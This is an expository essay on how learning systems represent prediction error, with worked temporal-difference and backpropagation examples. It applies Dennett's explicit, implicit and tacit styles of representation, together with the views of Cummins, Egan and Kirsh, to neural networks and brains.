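# Explicit, implicit and tacit representation of error in learning systems

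## Prediction error in learning systems

A prediction error is the difference between what a system predicted and what it got. Psychologists use the idea to model how an animal comes to expect food after a sound, neuroscientists look for prediction errors in the firing of brain cells, and engineers use them to train artificial neural networks. The process is much the same in each field. The learner makes a prediction, observes the outcome, and changes so that its next prediction is closer to outcomes of that kind.

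It is less obvious where the error is during learning. A system may have a part whose activity rises and falls with the size of the error. It may hold both the prediction and the outcome without subtracting one from the other. Or the only sign of the error may be that a connection inside the system has become slightly stronger. The same learning can occur in any of these cases, and people disagree about which of them count as representing an error. The disagreement matters most to theories that tie pleasure and pain to prediction error, because they need the error to be in the system in some form.

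### The temporal-difference error

Suppose a forecaster on Monday gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, then on Tuesday, with another day's evidence, gives 60%. The forecaster could wait until Saturday and correct Monday's estimate against the actual weather. But Tuesday's estimate is probably better, so the forecaster can lower Monday's estimate straight away. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers, takes this example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton published the first formal results on this quicker way of learning in 1988 and called it temporal-difference (TD) learning, because the learner compares predictions made at different times.

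TD learning belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent (an animal, a robot, a program) can learn to act well from reward. Reward here is a number that arrives after an action. Value is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a state, meaning the situation the agent is in. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee. Drinking it is rewarding, while grinding the beans is not, but grinding has value because it leads to the drinking.

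The TD error, written δ (delta), compares the value of a state with what the agent finds one step later:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) is the value the agent had given to the old state, which serves as the prediction. V(s′) is the value of the new state, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later reward count for less. The sum r + γV(s′) is a revised estimate of the old state's value, better than the original because it includes the reward actually received. The error δ is this revised estimate minus V(s), so it is positive when things went better than predicted and negative when they went worse. The agent then adds a fraction of the error to the old value, giving V(s) + αδ, where α (alpha) is the learning rate.

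Suppose a state has a value of 0.4. The agent leaves this state, receives a final reward of 1, and the episode ends. No state follows, so V(s′) is 0 and the discount has no effect. The error is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises by 0.06 to 0.46. If the same thing happens again, the error is 0.54 and the value rises to 0.514. With further repetitions, the value approaches 1 in smaller and smaller steps. If the reward had not come the first time, the error would have been −0.4 and the value would have dropped to 0.36.

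An error can also arise without a reward. If an earlier state has a value of 0.3 and leads, unrewarded, to the state now worth 0.46, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the error is 0 + (0.9 × 0.46) − 0.3 = 0.114. The error is positive because the agent has reached a better state than it predicted. Over many visits, such errors spread value back from a reward to the states that come before it.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, points out that the error in a prediction made at one moment is not available until the next. Whatever computes δ therefore needs the old prediction, or a way to recompute it, at that point.

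The chapter also has a worked case about driving home, which shows that one mistake can come in several sizes depending on when the learner measures it. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute journey and revises the estimate along the way:

| Moment | Predicted total (minutes) | Change at the next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 30 | +10 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 40 | −5 |
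| Leaving the highway | 35 | +5 |
| Behind a truck on a secondary road | 40 | +3 |
| Turning into the home street | 43 | 0 |
| Arriving | 43 | |

The last column gives the TD errors. A Monte Carlo learner, which waits until the end of the journey, would compare the 35 minutes predicted on leaving the highway with the 43 the journey took, and find an error of 8. The TD learner computes errors of 5, 3 and then 0, which add up to 8. The textbook proves that the Monte Carlo error always equals the sum of the TD errors (with later errors discounted), as long as the values stay fixed during the episode. So the error of 8 is in some sense present in the TD learner, although no single step produces it.

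The Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, an older relative of TD learning from psychology, is based on the idea that an animal learns only when something surprises it. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) explains that the model works trial by trial. It compares the reward with the prediction and has no term for the next state, so it cannot capture how events unfold within a trial. The two models agree exactly on the worked example because the reward ends the episode.

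### Weights, activations and gradients

So far the value has been a number in a list, but neural networks, artificial or biological, often have no such list. An artificial network consists of many simple units joined by connections. A unit's activation is its activity while the network processes an input, and it changes when the next input arrives. A weight is the strength of a connection, which persists between inputs and is changed by learning. Roughly, each unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products, and passes on the result.

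Learning then means finding out which weights to change. The crudest method, which *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* calls "twiddle", is to nudge one weight a little and see whether the total error falls. If it does, the nudge was in the right direction. If not, the weight should move the other way or stay where it was. The same test is then repeated for the next weight. This works, but very slowly. Nudging every weight in this way would reveal the gradient, which is how much and in which direction a small change to each weight would change the total error.

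The worked example fits into a network with one connection. The input unit has an activation of 1 and the weight is 0.4, so the output is 0.4. The correct output is 1, which makes the error 0.6. The total error is defined as half the square of this difference, or 0.18, so that misses in either direction add to the total. Raising the weight to 0.41 lowers the total to about 0.174, a fall of roughly 0.006 for an increase of 0.01. As the increase gets smaller, the change in the total divided by the change in the weight approaches the gradient, −0.6. Moving the weight against the gradient by a tenth of that amount takes it to 0.46, as before. In this network, the error and the gradient are the same number with opposite signs. This is no longer true of every connection if the network gains two more with weights of zero, one from a silent unit and one from a unit with an activation of 0.5. The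 error is still 0.6, but the gradient is 0 for the silent unit's connection and −0.3 for the other, so the three connections have different gradients.

Training a network with many layers requires gradients for weights far from the output. Engineers compute these with backpropagation, which starts from the errors at the output and passes them backward layer by layer, using the same weights that carried activity forward. *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* gives the formula: the change to a weight is proportional to the error of the receiving unit multiplied by the activity of the sending unit. The error for each unit and the gradient for each weight are therefore different quantities, and a system might store one without ever storing the other.

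A single error number shared by the whole network, such as δ, is easier to deliver, but it does not separate the units that contributed to a mistake from those that did not. The learner has to estimate each unit's contribution from correlations between its activity and the overall score, and these estimates get noisier as the network grows. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, trained a small three-layer network to match a given function by several methods. Learning was slow when every unit received the same reward signal. The error fell quickly with backpropagation and with their own method, which sends the output errors back through fixed random connections. On a test of recognising handwritten digits, their method reached 2.1% mean error against 2.4% for backpropagation, even though the signals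 it delivered to each unit never matched the exact ones.

Whether brains have errors for individual neurons is an open question. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) argues that global signals cannot support complex learning on the scale of the brain, and models the cortex with separate populations of error neurons. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports what it calls the first biological evidence for neuron-specific teaching signals, found in the branches through which cortical cells receive input. Standard backpropagation is a poor guide to how a brain would learn this way because, as *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes, each weight change depends on an error computed elsewhere in the network, not on information available at the connection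 itself. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* adds that backpropagation's errors change only the weights and do not directly affect the network's activity. Once trained, a network can run without computing errors.

### Fitting a rule, computing an error, representing an error

The update in the worked example can also be written as a weighted average. Adding a tenth of the prediction error (1 − 0.4 = 0.6) to the old value of 0.4 gives 0.46, and so does adding nine tenths of the old value to a tenth of the reward (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1). A device that computes the weighted average will therefore match the error-correcting rule on every trial, but no quantity inside it need ever equal the prediction error, which is 0.6 in this example.

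This device fits the rule. The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, drew the contrast between fitting and guiding with an example about Danish schoolboys. Boys at one school learn English from a Latinate grammar, and boys at another learn it from a modern one. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Similarly, falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies without being guided by it.

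Quine held that a rule guides someone only if that person knows it and can state it, a standard no neuron meets. He was wary of linguists' claim that speakers follow rules they cannot state, and he asked what evidence could favour one such rule over another that fits equally well. His question also applies to learning systems, but investigators have a better chance of answering it there than with speakers, because they can inspect every intermediate step in an artificial network and can sometimes record from the relevant cells in an animal.

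Behavioural data alone seldom reveal which quantities a brain computes as it learns. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared two models of nine mice learning to collect a reward that followed a cue. One model learned values, and the other adjusted the animal's way of acting directly, with the same number of free parameters. The direct model fitted significantly better. This is evidence about what kind of learning the mice do, but it does not identify the quantities their brains compute. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) also argues that such direct methods still require value for learning, even though they can choose actions without it.

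Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* gives a definition of addition that extends easily to prediction error. A physical system adds if its states can be mapped onto numbers so that the states for any two numbers cause the state for their sum. By the same standard, a system computes a prediction error if the states that map onto the outcome and the prediction cause a further state that maps onto the difference between them. The mixing device computes a weighted average and has no state that maps onto this difference.

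Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical state that carries information, from its content, the information carried. In the worked example, the vehicle might be a unit with an activation of 0.6, and the content would be that the outcome exceeded the prediction by 0.6. Many accounts also require a reader, more often called a consumer, which is a part of the system that takes the state as input and acts on it according to its content. Here the reader would be the mechanism that multiplies the 0.6 by the learning rate and adjusts the value. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of tree rings. The number of rings tracks the tree's age, and a forester can use it, but nothing in the tree reads the rings, so for the tree they represent nothing. Similarly, a scientist with an electrode may be able to read an error from a neuron whose firing correlates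 with it, even if no part of the brain does.

Content can also be indicative, describing how things are, or imperative, directing the system that reads it to do something. An error signal could plausibly have both kinds, such as "better than predicted by 0.6" and "raise the value". A representation must also be capable of being wrong. If the unit's value is 0.6 when the true difference between outcome and prediction was 0.2, it misrepresents the prediction error. This misrepresentation is distinct from the prediction error itself.

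There is no agreement on what determines a representation's content. According to teleosemantics, the most popular family of theories, a state represents whatever it or its reader has the biological function of dealing with. Egan objects that functions are too indeterminate to settle this. When a frog snaps at a fly, the function of the state that triggers its tongue could be to detect flies, food, or small dark moving things. On Egan's view, the states themselves are real, but their content is partly a gloss that theorists add to suit what they want to explain. If so, whether a neuron represents an error depends partly on the theorist's aims, whereas teleosemantics would make it a fact about the neuron's history. Egan also holds, following the philosopher William Ramsey, that a state that merely relays a cause to the next state should not count as a representation. The reader requirement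 does not rule such states out if a "reader" is just whatever comes next in the chain, and nearly everything in the brain would then represent something.

### Valence, and three ways to hold an error

Valence is the positive or negative quality of a state for the system that has it, as in pleasure and pain. A TD error also has a sign, and some theories of valence build on this resemblance. The sign alone does not determine valence, since for the driver above a positive error meant getting home late. The form of the error may matter just as much. On one possible theory, a state is unpleasant because it informs the rest of the system that things are going worse than predicted. This requires a vehicle that is present at the time and a reader that responds to it. On another, a state is unpleasant simply because it changes the system away from whatever it was doing. This requires much less, perhaps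 so little that the mixing device qualifies. If valence depends on how a system holds its errors, two systems could learn identically and still differ in valence.

The worked example can illustrate three cases. In a system with a dedicated error signal, some unit or group of units has an activity of 0.6 when the reward arrives. Dopamine neurons are the best-known candidate for such a signal. In a system where the error is only recoverable from activity, one unit is at 0.4 and another at 1. No unit is at 0.6, but anything with access to both could find the error by subtraction. In a system with only a weight change, a connection goes from 0.40 to 0.46, and only that difference of 0.06 remains after the activity has died away. Real systems may combine these cases, since one with a dedicated signal will normally change its weights too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit,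 implicit and tacit representation offers a way to sort them.

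## Dennett's explicit, implicit and tacit representation

Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation" appeared in 1982–83, and he reprinted it in *The Intentional Stance* in 1987. Many cognitive scientists then treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols, much as a program manipulates strings of code. Dennett thought this had led them to focus on the kind of representation that programmers write into a computer. He argued that computers also hold information in other ways, some of which might be a better model for the mind.

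### The three styles

Information is explicit in a system when three conditions hold. The system must contain a physical item, such as a string of characters, in a place where it can affect what the system does. The item must belong to a set of items that have meanings under some interpretation, as words do in a language. And the system must have a mechanism that reads the item. A shopping list in a robot's memory is explicit for the robot if some part of the robot can read the list and act on it, but the same list taped to its back is not explicit for it.

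Reading in this sense does not require awareness. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, points out that people can never become conscious of most of what their visual system processes, though the brain may well represent it explicitly. An animal could therefore have an error signal that meets all three conditions without feeling anything when it fires.

Information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears". This system implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question of its ears has never come up. The definition does not require the system to be able to draw the conclusion.

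Dennett developed the idea of tacit representation less fully, and explained it mainly through the example of a pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 + 2, the calculator shows 4. Its only explicit representations are the question, the answer and some intermediate results. It does not look the answer up, and it contains no stated rules of addition from which to derive it. Engineers arranged its circuits so that the outputs agree with arithmetic, so the calculator represents the truths of arithmetic tacitly, in the way it works. Spitzer compares it with a calculator that uses a lookup table, whose entries would be explicit because the machine consults them. An ordinary calculator can add because of its circuits, but it does not consult them.

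The calculator can have arithmetic built in because arithmetic never changes. Dennett's second example concerns information that does change. An automatic lift runs one program on working days and another at nights and weekends. While the weekend program is running, the lift behaves appropriately for the weekend, but no item in it means "it is the weekend". Dennett called this kind of representation transiently tacit. A machine with many such routines, each with its own trigger, could behave quite flexibly, but the routines could not share the information they had picked up. On Dennett's account, explicit representation becomes useful as situations multiply, because it is then more efficient to store items that many routines can read.

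So tacit competence comes first, a point Dennett credited to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If a calculator had to consult a stored rule to add, it would also need the ability to find and apply that rule. If that ability depended on another stored rule, it would need a further ability to apply that one, and so on without end. At some point the machine must do the right thing without consulting anything. Steiner notes that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the view that thought operates on explicit symbols, accepted this too. They held that a system may store some of its rules, but others must be hardwired. The two sides disagree about whether the hardwired part represents anything.

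The same is true of a system with an explicit error signal. Something must turn the error into a change of value, normally without a stored instruction, so even a learner that represents its errors explicitly will usually have only a tacit grasp of what to do with them.

### The chess program and its queen

The calculator does what its designers meant it to do, but in an earlier example of Dennett's, a program behaves as if it followed a rule that nobody gave it. The designer of a chess program told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett saw the habit as an unmysterious by-product of the processes the programmers wrote.

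Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, described several ways the designer's remark could be true. He first set aside an uninteresting one, in which a program might contain a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in circumstances that occur early in most games. The program would then construct an explicit goal of moving the queen while it was running, although the programmers never wrote that goal down. The interesting case is a program that never constructs such a goal.

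The information may lie in the order in which the program does things. Cummins imagines a program that diagnoses faulty circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. While it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, because it could not otherwise have reached that step. It does not need to store this in memory. Cummins calls such information control-implicit. A chess program could acquire its habit in the same way if it considered its lowest-rated pieces first and turned to the queen only when no other piece had an acceptable move. If its scoring favoured aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, the other pieces would seldom have an acceptable move and the program would turn to the queen too soon.

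Information can also lie partly in the surroundings, and Cummins calls this domain-implicit information. Someone might give directions to a house entirely in terms of left turns, right turns and parked cars. Nobody could work out the address from the directions alone. They would have to follow them on the ground or on a detailed map, and if the neighbours parked elsewhere, the directions would lead to the wrong house. Similarly, the chess program might have weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins thinks it is then misleading to say that the program thinks anything about its queen, since bringing the queen out is the opponent's goal.

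Finally, the program might contain an instruction to bring out the queen early in the game. Even then, Cummins denies that the program represents the rule. In his view, the program only executes the rule, much as a rubber band executes the rule of stretching when pulled. The program does represent the position on the board, because other instructions make it build a record of the position that it can revise and use as a premise in its reasoning. It cannot reason from the queen rule or weigh evidence against it.

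Cummins accepts that inexplicit information is in the system and helps to explain what the system does, but he denies that it amounts to knowledge or belief, even of a tacit kind. Dennett, by contrast, was willing to call the calculator's competence a representation. The disagreement is partly about words, but Cummins's cases also show that information without an explicit item can be in the step that a process has reached, the physical structure that carries out the process, or the environment.

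### Does a tacit representation represent anything?

*Does the Eye Know Calculus?* takes from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird the rule that a cyclist should turn the handlebars so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of the speed. People who ride well roughly conform to this rule without having heard of it. They might not represent the rule at all, just as a falling stone conforms to a law without representing anything, or they might follow it unconsciously, as a cook can follow a recipe.

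In 1988 a commentator on Dennett's book argued that a computer's arithmetic circuits no more contain representations of arithmetic than a paper aeroplane in flight contains representations of aerodynamics. The commentator accepted that the laws of arithmetic may have representation in the circuits in the sense that a citizen has representation in Washington, because engineers designed the circuits to conform to those laws. But representation in this sense does not require the circuits to contain any representations. The objection is stronger if a representation needs a reader, because no part of the computer takes the circuits as input and acts on their content. Spitzer, who defends tacit representations, also says that the system does not use them.

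Spitzer's defence relies on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of representation, which says that a state must carry information about something and have the function of doing so. A state carries information about a thing, roughly, if the thing reliably causes it. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because that is not its function. Spitzer argues that tacit representations meet both conditions. A swimmer who can do a flip-turn has information about how to do one, and the calculator's circuits hold information about how to add. The circuits have this function by design, but natural selection can also confer it. A female cricket finds a mate with the help of a tube in her body that transmits only the frequency of her own species' song, so that each burst of song turns her towards the male. The philosopher Andy Clark did not think this involved anything worth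 calling an internal representation, but on Spitzer's view the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate.

The argument is weakest for the calculator. Spitzer uses "information" in an everyday sense, but Dretske's first condition, on the reading above, requires a causal connection. The truths of arithmetic do not vary, so no change in them could have caused a change in the circuits. The circuits may not meet the second condition either. Engineers gave them the function of adding, which is not obviously the same as the function of carrying information about how to add. A heart has the function of pumping, but few people would say that it represents how to pump. The argument may be stronger for learned competence, because past rewards cause a learned weight to have its strength, and Dretske allowed that learning can confer functions. Ramsey, however, doubts that weights represent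 anything.

Quine's problem about rules that fit equally well also arises for tacit representation. The philosopher Martin Davies (1990) proposed a causal test, on which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if a single state in it is the common cause of all the behaviour that fits the rule. Suppose that damage to one part of a calculator makes it fail every sum that involves carrying. That part was the common cause of many correct answers, so it is reasonable to say that the calculator had a rule for carrying. If similar damage to a lookup table spoils only one answer, the table has no such rule.

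Davies's test can distinguish two learners that behave alike, such as the one that computes the error and the one that only averages the old value with the reward. Suppose an experimenter doubles the final step in each, so that the first adds a fifth of the error instead of a tenth, and the second adds a fifth of the reward instead of a tenth. When the reward is 1, the first learner goes from 0.4 to 0.52, and it still approaches 1 over many trials. The second still keeps nine tenths of the old value, so it goes from 0.4 to 0.56 and approaches 2 over many trials. The intervention shows, as the learners' earlier behaviour could not, that the first has a part on which all its corrections depend and the second does not.

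The test establishes which rule is at work in the system, but passing it does not show that the part represents the rule, since the shape of a paper aeroplane's wing is also a common cause of much of what the plane does. The test therefore does not answer the 1988 objection.

The 1988 commentator also thought that Dennett's list had a gap. Computer scientists distinguish declarative knowledge, which a program stores as statements in a database, from procedural knowledge, which it stores as rules that it runs. The programmer can see these rules, and they often exist as separate components. But they are not in the database and do not follow from anything in it, so the program represents them neither explicitly nor implicitly. They are also not much like the calculator's circuits, which contain no separate item for each rule.

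Cummins's distinctions provide a reply. When a chess program runs on an ordinary computer, an interpreter program reads its rules and carries them out. The rules are explicit for the interpreter, which has a mechanism for reading them, while the chess program merely executes them. If engineers built the same chess program directly into a circuit, nothing would read the rules, so they would not be explicit for anything. A physical item can therefore be explicit for one system and not for another on the same machine. This reply fills the gap, but it means that we have to specify which system is meant to read an error before we can say whether the error is explicit.

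### Features in neural networks

Rules in a program are at least separate items, but the things a neural network has learned seldom are. Steiner distinguishes storage in which each item has its own physical state from storage in which one set of connections holds many items, so that two pieces of knowledge can have exactly the same vehicle. Fodor held that an explicit content must have its own item with its own structure, as a sentence does. By this standard, what a network stores in its weights is not explicit. Under a looser definition, which Steiner takes from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner, a content is explicit if some internal state has the function of indicating it. Steiner objects that weights might then count as explicit too, leaving it unclear what "implicit" would mean.

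Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, allowed that the elements of such networks need not all have an interpretation. Researchers have argued over much the same issue in modern networks. Those working in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the interactions of its parts, have mainly looked for "features". One proposed definition of a feature, from *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage and colleagues, is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition assumes that a network has a dedicated item for each thing it represents.

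*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay, argues that the weaker versions of the assumption are probably true and the strong ones probably false. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team who was writing in a personal capacity, named Dennett as a key influence and later wrote that the strong view had been extremely widespread among interpretability researchers. If a language model had a habit like the chess program's habit with its queen, a complete list of the model's features might not include it. Someone who searched the list for the habit might then wrongly conclude that the model did not have it.

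Smith also distinguished the claim that networks represent features linearly, which means roughly that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, from the claim that each feature has a meaning people can understand. Either could be true without the other. A network could have an explicit item for everything it represents, but in a format more complicated than a direction, or it could use directions whose meanings nobody can put into words. If researchers look for an error as a direction in a network's activations and do not find one, the error may still be explicit in another format.

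Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". *What the hell is a representation anyway* shows that Chris Olah and his colleagues sometimes use it for things inside a network, which weights connect to one another, and sometimes for things in the input, such as a cat's whiskers. This is the difference between a representation's vehicle and its content. An "error feature" could likewise be a state of the network or the fact that a prediction was wrong, and a prediction can be wrong without any part of the network registering the error.

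### How much a system represents implicitly

Critics of tacit representation say that it may amount to too little. Implicit representation has the opposite problem, because a system implicitly represents far too much. A system that holds the prediction 0.4 and the outcome 1 implicitly represents their difference, 0.6. But on the same grounds it implicitly represents their sum, 1.4, their average, 0.7, and the square root of the sum multiplied by nineteen. Of these, only the difference is relevant to learning from the mistake. So the system does implicitly represent its error, but this doesn't distinguish the error from the countless other things it implicitly represents.

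Whether the difference follows from the stored numbers depends on what counts as logic. The statements "the prediction was 0.4" and "the outcome was 1" do not yield 0.6 by logic alone, because subtraction belongs to arithmetic. If the system must also represent arithmetic explicitly, a network that stores only the two numbers does not implicitly represent its error. If it need not, the error does follow, but every truth of arithmetic would also follow from whatever any system represents. A pocket calculator would then represent arithmetic implicitly, which Dennett denied.

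The two numbers must also have the right content. If one unit means "the reward is 0.4" and another means "the reward is 1", they contradict each other. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the system would implicitly represent that the error was 0.6, and also that it was 17. The error follows sensibly only if the first unit means "the predicted reward was 0.4". A system must therefore distinguish its predictions from its observations before it can implicitly represent an error.

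One remedy is to count only what a system could actually derive, which can differ from what its stored statements imply. The programming language Prolog, for example, answers questions by searching for a proof from stored facts and rules. Standard versions follow one line of search as far as it goes before trying another, so they can get stuck on an endless line and never reach a conclusion that the facts imply. They can also use built-in arithmetic routines to reach answers that do not follow logically from the stored facts. Philosophers and computer scientists have considered weaker logics to suit particular reasoners, for instance by limiting the length of the steps they can take. The error would then be implicit in a system that could reach it within the limit. But any such limit makes implicitness depend on how much work a system must do to extract a piece of information, and David Kirsh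 based his own criterion for explicitness on that amount of work.

### A prediction error in each style

Dennett's definitions, applied to errors, give hypotheses that we can test on real systems. A system represents its error explicitly if it contains a physical state that varies with the difference between outcome and prediction, and a mechanism that responds to the state as a difference. The hypothesis that a system does this fails if nothing responds to the state, or if the mechanism responds to it as something else, such as the size of the reward. The second possibility can be hard to rule out early in learning, because a learner that predicts 0 and receives a reward of 1 also has an error of 1.

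An implicit error requires an explicit prediction and an explicit outcome, on the same scale and about the same event. The system must also hold both at once. This constrains TD learning, because the outcome comes a step after the prediction.

A tacit error is harder to describe. A system could change just as if it had computed an error, without any state that stands for the error. Such a system has a competence, because it works in a way that improves its predictions. But an error is a particular fact, such as that this outcome exceeded this prediction by 0.6. The calculator tacitly represents how to add, but that does not mean it tacitly represents each mistake its user makes. The lift is a better model of tacit error, because the program it is running carries information about a passing state of affairs.

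A learner could hold the sign of its error the way the lift holds the day of the week. Suppose it compares the outcome with its prediction, then runs one routine to raise the value or another to lower it. It runs the raising routine only when the outcome is better than predicted, so the fact that this routine is running carries that information, and no separate item has to represent it. In Cummins's terms, the information is control-implicit. The choice of routine need not carry any information about the size of the error.

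Dennett's explicit, implicit and tacit categories probably don't correspond exactly to errors that have a dedicated signal, errors that something could work out from activity, and errors that leave only a weight change. An error with a dedicated signal is not explicit if nothing reads the signal. When something does read it, the system often holds the prediction and the outcome as well, so the error is both explicit and implicit. The averaging learner never computes a difference, but during the update it holds both 0.4 and 1. If its mechanism for mixing them counts as a reader, the error is implicit for that moment.

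After the update only the weight remains, and it is not clear that a weight of 0.46 represents an error in any of Dennett's three styles. The weight might have been 0.40 before a reward of 1, giving an error of 0.6, or 0.50 before a reward of 0.1, giving an error of −0.4. Either way, the learner ends up in the same state and will behave the same way on the next trial. If the weight tacitly represents anything, the best candidate is the current prediction, which is 0.46 in both cases. The error can be recovered only by comparing the new weight with the old one, so a learner that keeps no record of the old weight cannot recover it.

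## Kirsh's accessibility criterion for explicitness

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh set out his criterion in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), which describes computation as making implicit information explicit. Someone who works out the cube root of 125 begins with a description that is not explicitly about the number 5 and ends with one that is. The cube root was already 5, so the calculation only makes that fact easier for a reader to access.

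### From written words to constant time

Kirsh thought we take our idea of explicitness from written language and apply it too quickly to minds. Steiner lists the four properties of words Kirsh had in mind. A word has a definite place on the page, where people can see it. It keeps its meaning when it moves to another sentence, apart from words like "I" and "here". It has a definite meaning. Anyone who understands the language can grasp this meaning immediately, without translation or interpretation.

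Availability depends on the reader as well as on the word, so a word can have the other properties without being readily available. In a word-search puzzle, "donkey" may run backwards along a diagonal. It has a place and a meaning, and a solver can copy it elsewhere, but only after hunting for it. If explicitness depends on structure, the word is explicit in the grid from the start, but if it depends on process, meaning what a reader must do to get the information, the word is not explicit until the solver finds it. Kirsh argued that our ordinary intuitions about explicitness are inconsistent, and this is one way they could be. He gave priority to process, and held that explicitness is mainly about how quickly a system can retrieve and use information.

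Kirsh replaced the four properties of words with four conditions. The system must be able to separate its symbols from one another easily. It must be trivial to identify each symbol and its meaning. The system must be able to read a symbol in constant time, and the symbol must fit within the attention span of whatever reads it. Finally, the information that a symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time, so a symbol does not explicitly encode a conclusion that the system reaches only after a long calculation.

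In computer science, an operation takes constant time if the number of steps does not grow with the amount of data. Suppose a program keeps a numbered list of its prediction errors from 1,000 trials. It can find the error on trial 512 in one step by going straight to entry 512, however long the list is. To find the trial with the largest error, it has to go through the whole list, which takes 1,000 steps, or 2,000 if the list is twice as long. The list contains everything needed to answer both questions, but on Kirsh's criterion only the error on trial 512 is explicit, unless the program also stores its worst trial so far.

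Constant time is a slightly odd requirement. If the program had a copy of the list sorted by size, it could check whether a particular error was on it by repeatedly halving the part left to search. That would take about 10 steps for 1,000 entries and 11 for 2,000, which is not constant time but is nearly as good. A lookup that always took an hour, however, would meet the requirement. A brain or network of fixed size can hold only a limited amount, so any search through its contents has a maximum length. For such systems, the requirement makes sense only if it means a time that is short as well as fixed.

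### Degrees of explicitness

In 2009 Kirsh restated the idea without a cut-off. He suggested that how explicitly a representation encodes information for a given creature depends on how much computation the creature must perform to extract it. "Fifth root of 3125" encodes the number 5 less explicitly than the numeral "5" does, because the reader has to compute the root. "Seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" also encodes 5, but even less explicitly for most people. Someone who had memorised the powers of 5 up to the seventeenth, however, would only have to remember the answer.

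Explicitness is therefore a matter of degree. Kirsh wrote in 2003 that a system does not necessarily represent what is implicit in it, even implicitly, if recovering that information would take too much computation. This reduces the amount of information that would count as implicitly represented if every logical consequence were included. A system that holds a prediction of 0.4 and an outcome of 1 could find the difference in one step, but many other consequences of the two numbers would take longer to work out than the system will last.

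Measuring explicitness by the amount of computation needed does not entirely solve the problem. The sum of the two numbers takes as little computation as the difference, so this measure alone does not single out the error. But if the system has a part that subtracts and no part that adds, it can compute the difference in one step and may be unable to compute the sum. Whether the error is close to explicit therefore depends on how the system works as well as on what information it stores.

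The measure also depends on what the reader wants to know. Anyone who reads decimal numbers can tell from the last digit of 3125 that the number is divisible by 5. In binary, the same number is 110000110101, and the reader has to do some arithmetic to find out whether 5 divides it. We therefore have to specify which information a state makes explicit.

### Explicit for one reader and not for another

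A person who has memorised the powers of 5 sees the same symbols as a person who has not. The difference is in the reader, and practice can change the reader without changing the representation. Kirsh's examples of practised readers include people who immediately grasp the taste of a wine or the structure of a piece of music, which a beginner would have to puzzle out.

Different parts of one system can also be different readers. Kirsh pointed out that human vision does much of its processing in parallel, so a person may take in something complex much faster from a picture than from a description in words. Similarly, suppose a unit in a learning system encodes the error after a reward as an activity of 0.6, and sends this to the part that adjusts the learned value. The error is explicit for that part. Another part receives only the prediction and the outcome, and would have to subtract one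 from the other. A part with no connection to any of these units cannot get the error at all.

Parallel processing also raises the question of whether to measure accessibility by time or by the amount of computation. A person adding 1,000 numbers performs 999 additions one after another, while a neural network unit with 1,000 incoming connections does the same amount of arithmetic in a single step. Kirsh's 1990 condition was about time and his 2009 measure was about the amount of computation, but he probably still had speed in mind, since he allowed that parallel systems can make information more explicit. If so, a quantity spread over a thousand units can be explicit for another unit that they all feed into.

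### Ease of use and variety of use

Steiner quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's 1992 suggestion to replace the single scale from implicit to explicit with two dimensions, how easily the system can use the information and in how many different ways. Some people can remember a telephone number only with the phone in their hand, or a lock's combination only while turning the dial. They use the information easily, but only for one purpose. Someone who can also say the number aloud, write it down and notice that it contains a birthday has the same information in a more explicit form.

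In *Deconstructing RTK*, a reply to critics of their theory of explicitness, the psychologists Perner and Dienes (1999) give an example closer to machine learning. A robot controlled by a neural network learns the way to a particular goal. If its information about the layout is mixed up with its information about the goal, it has to relearn much of the layout when the goal changes. A robot that kept the two separate could use what it knew about the layout to reach any goal. Perner and Dienes think rats probably do keep them separate, based on experiments that make a reward less attractive after the rats have learned to work for it.

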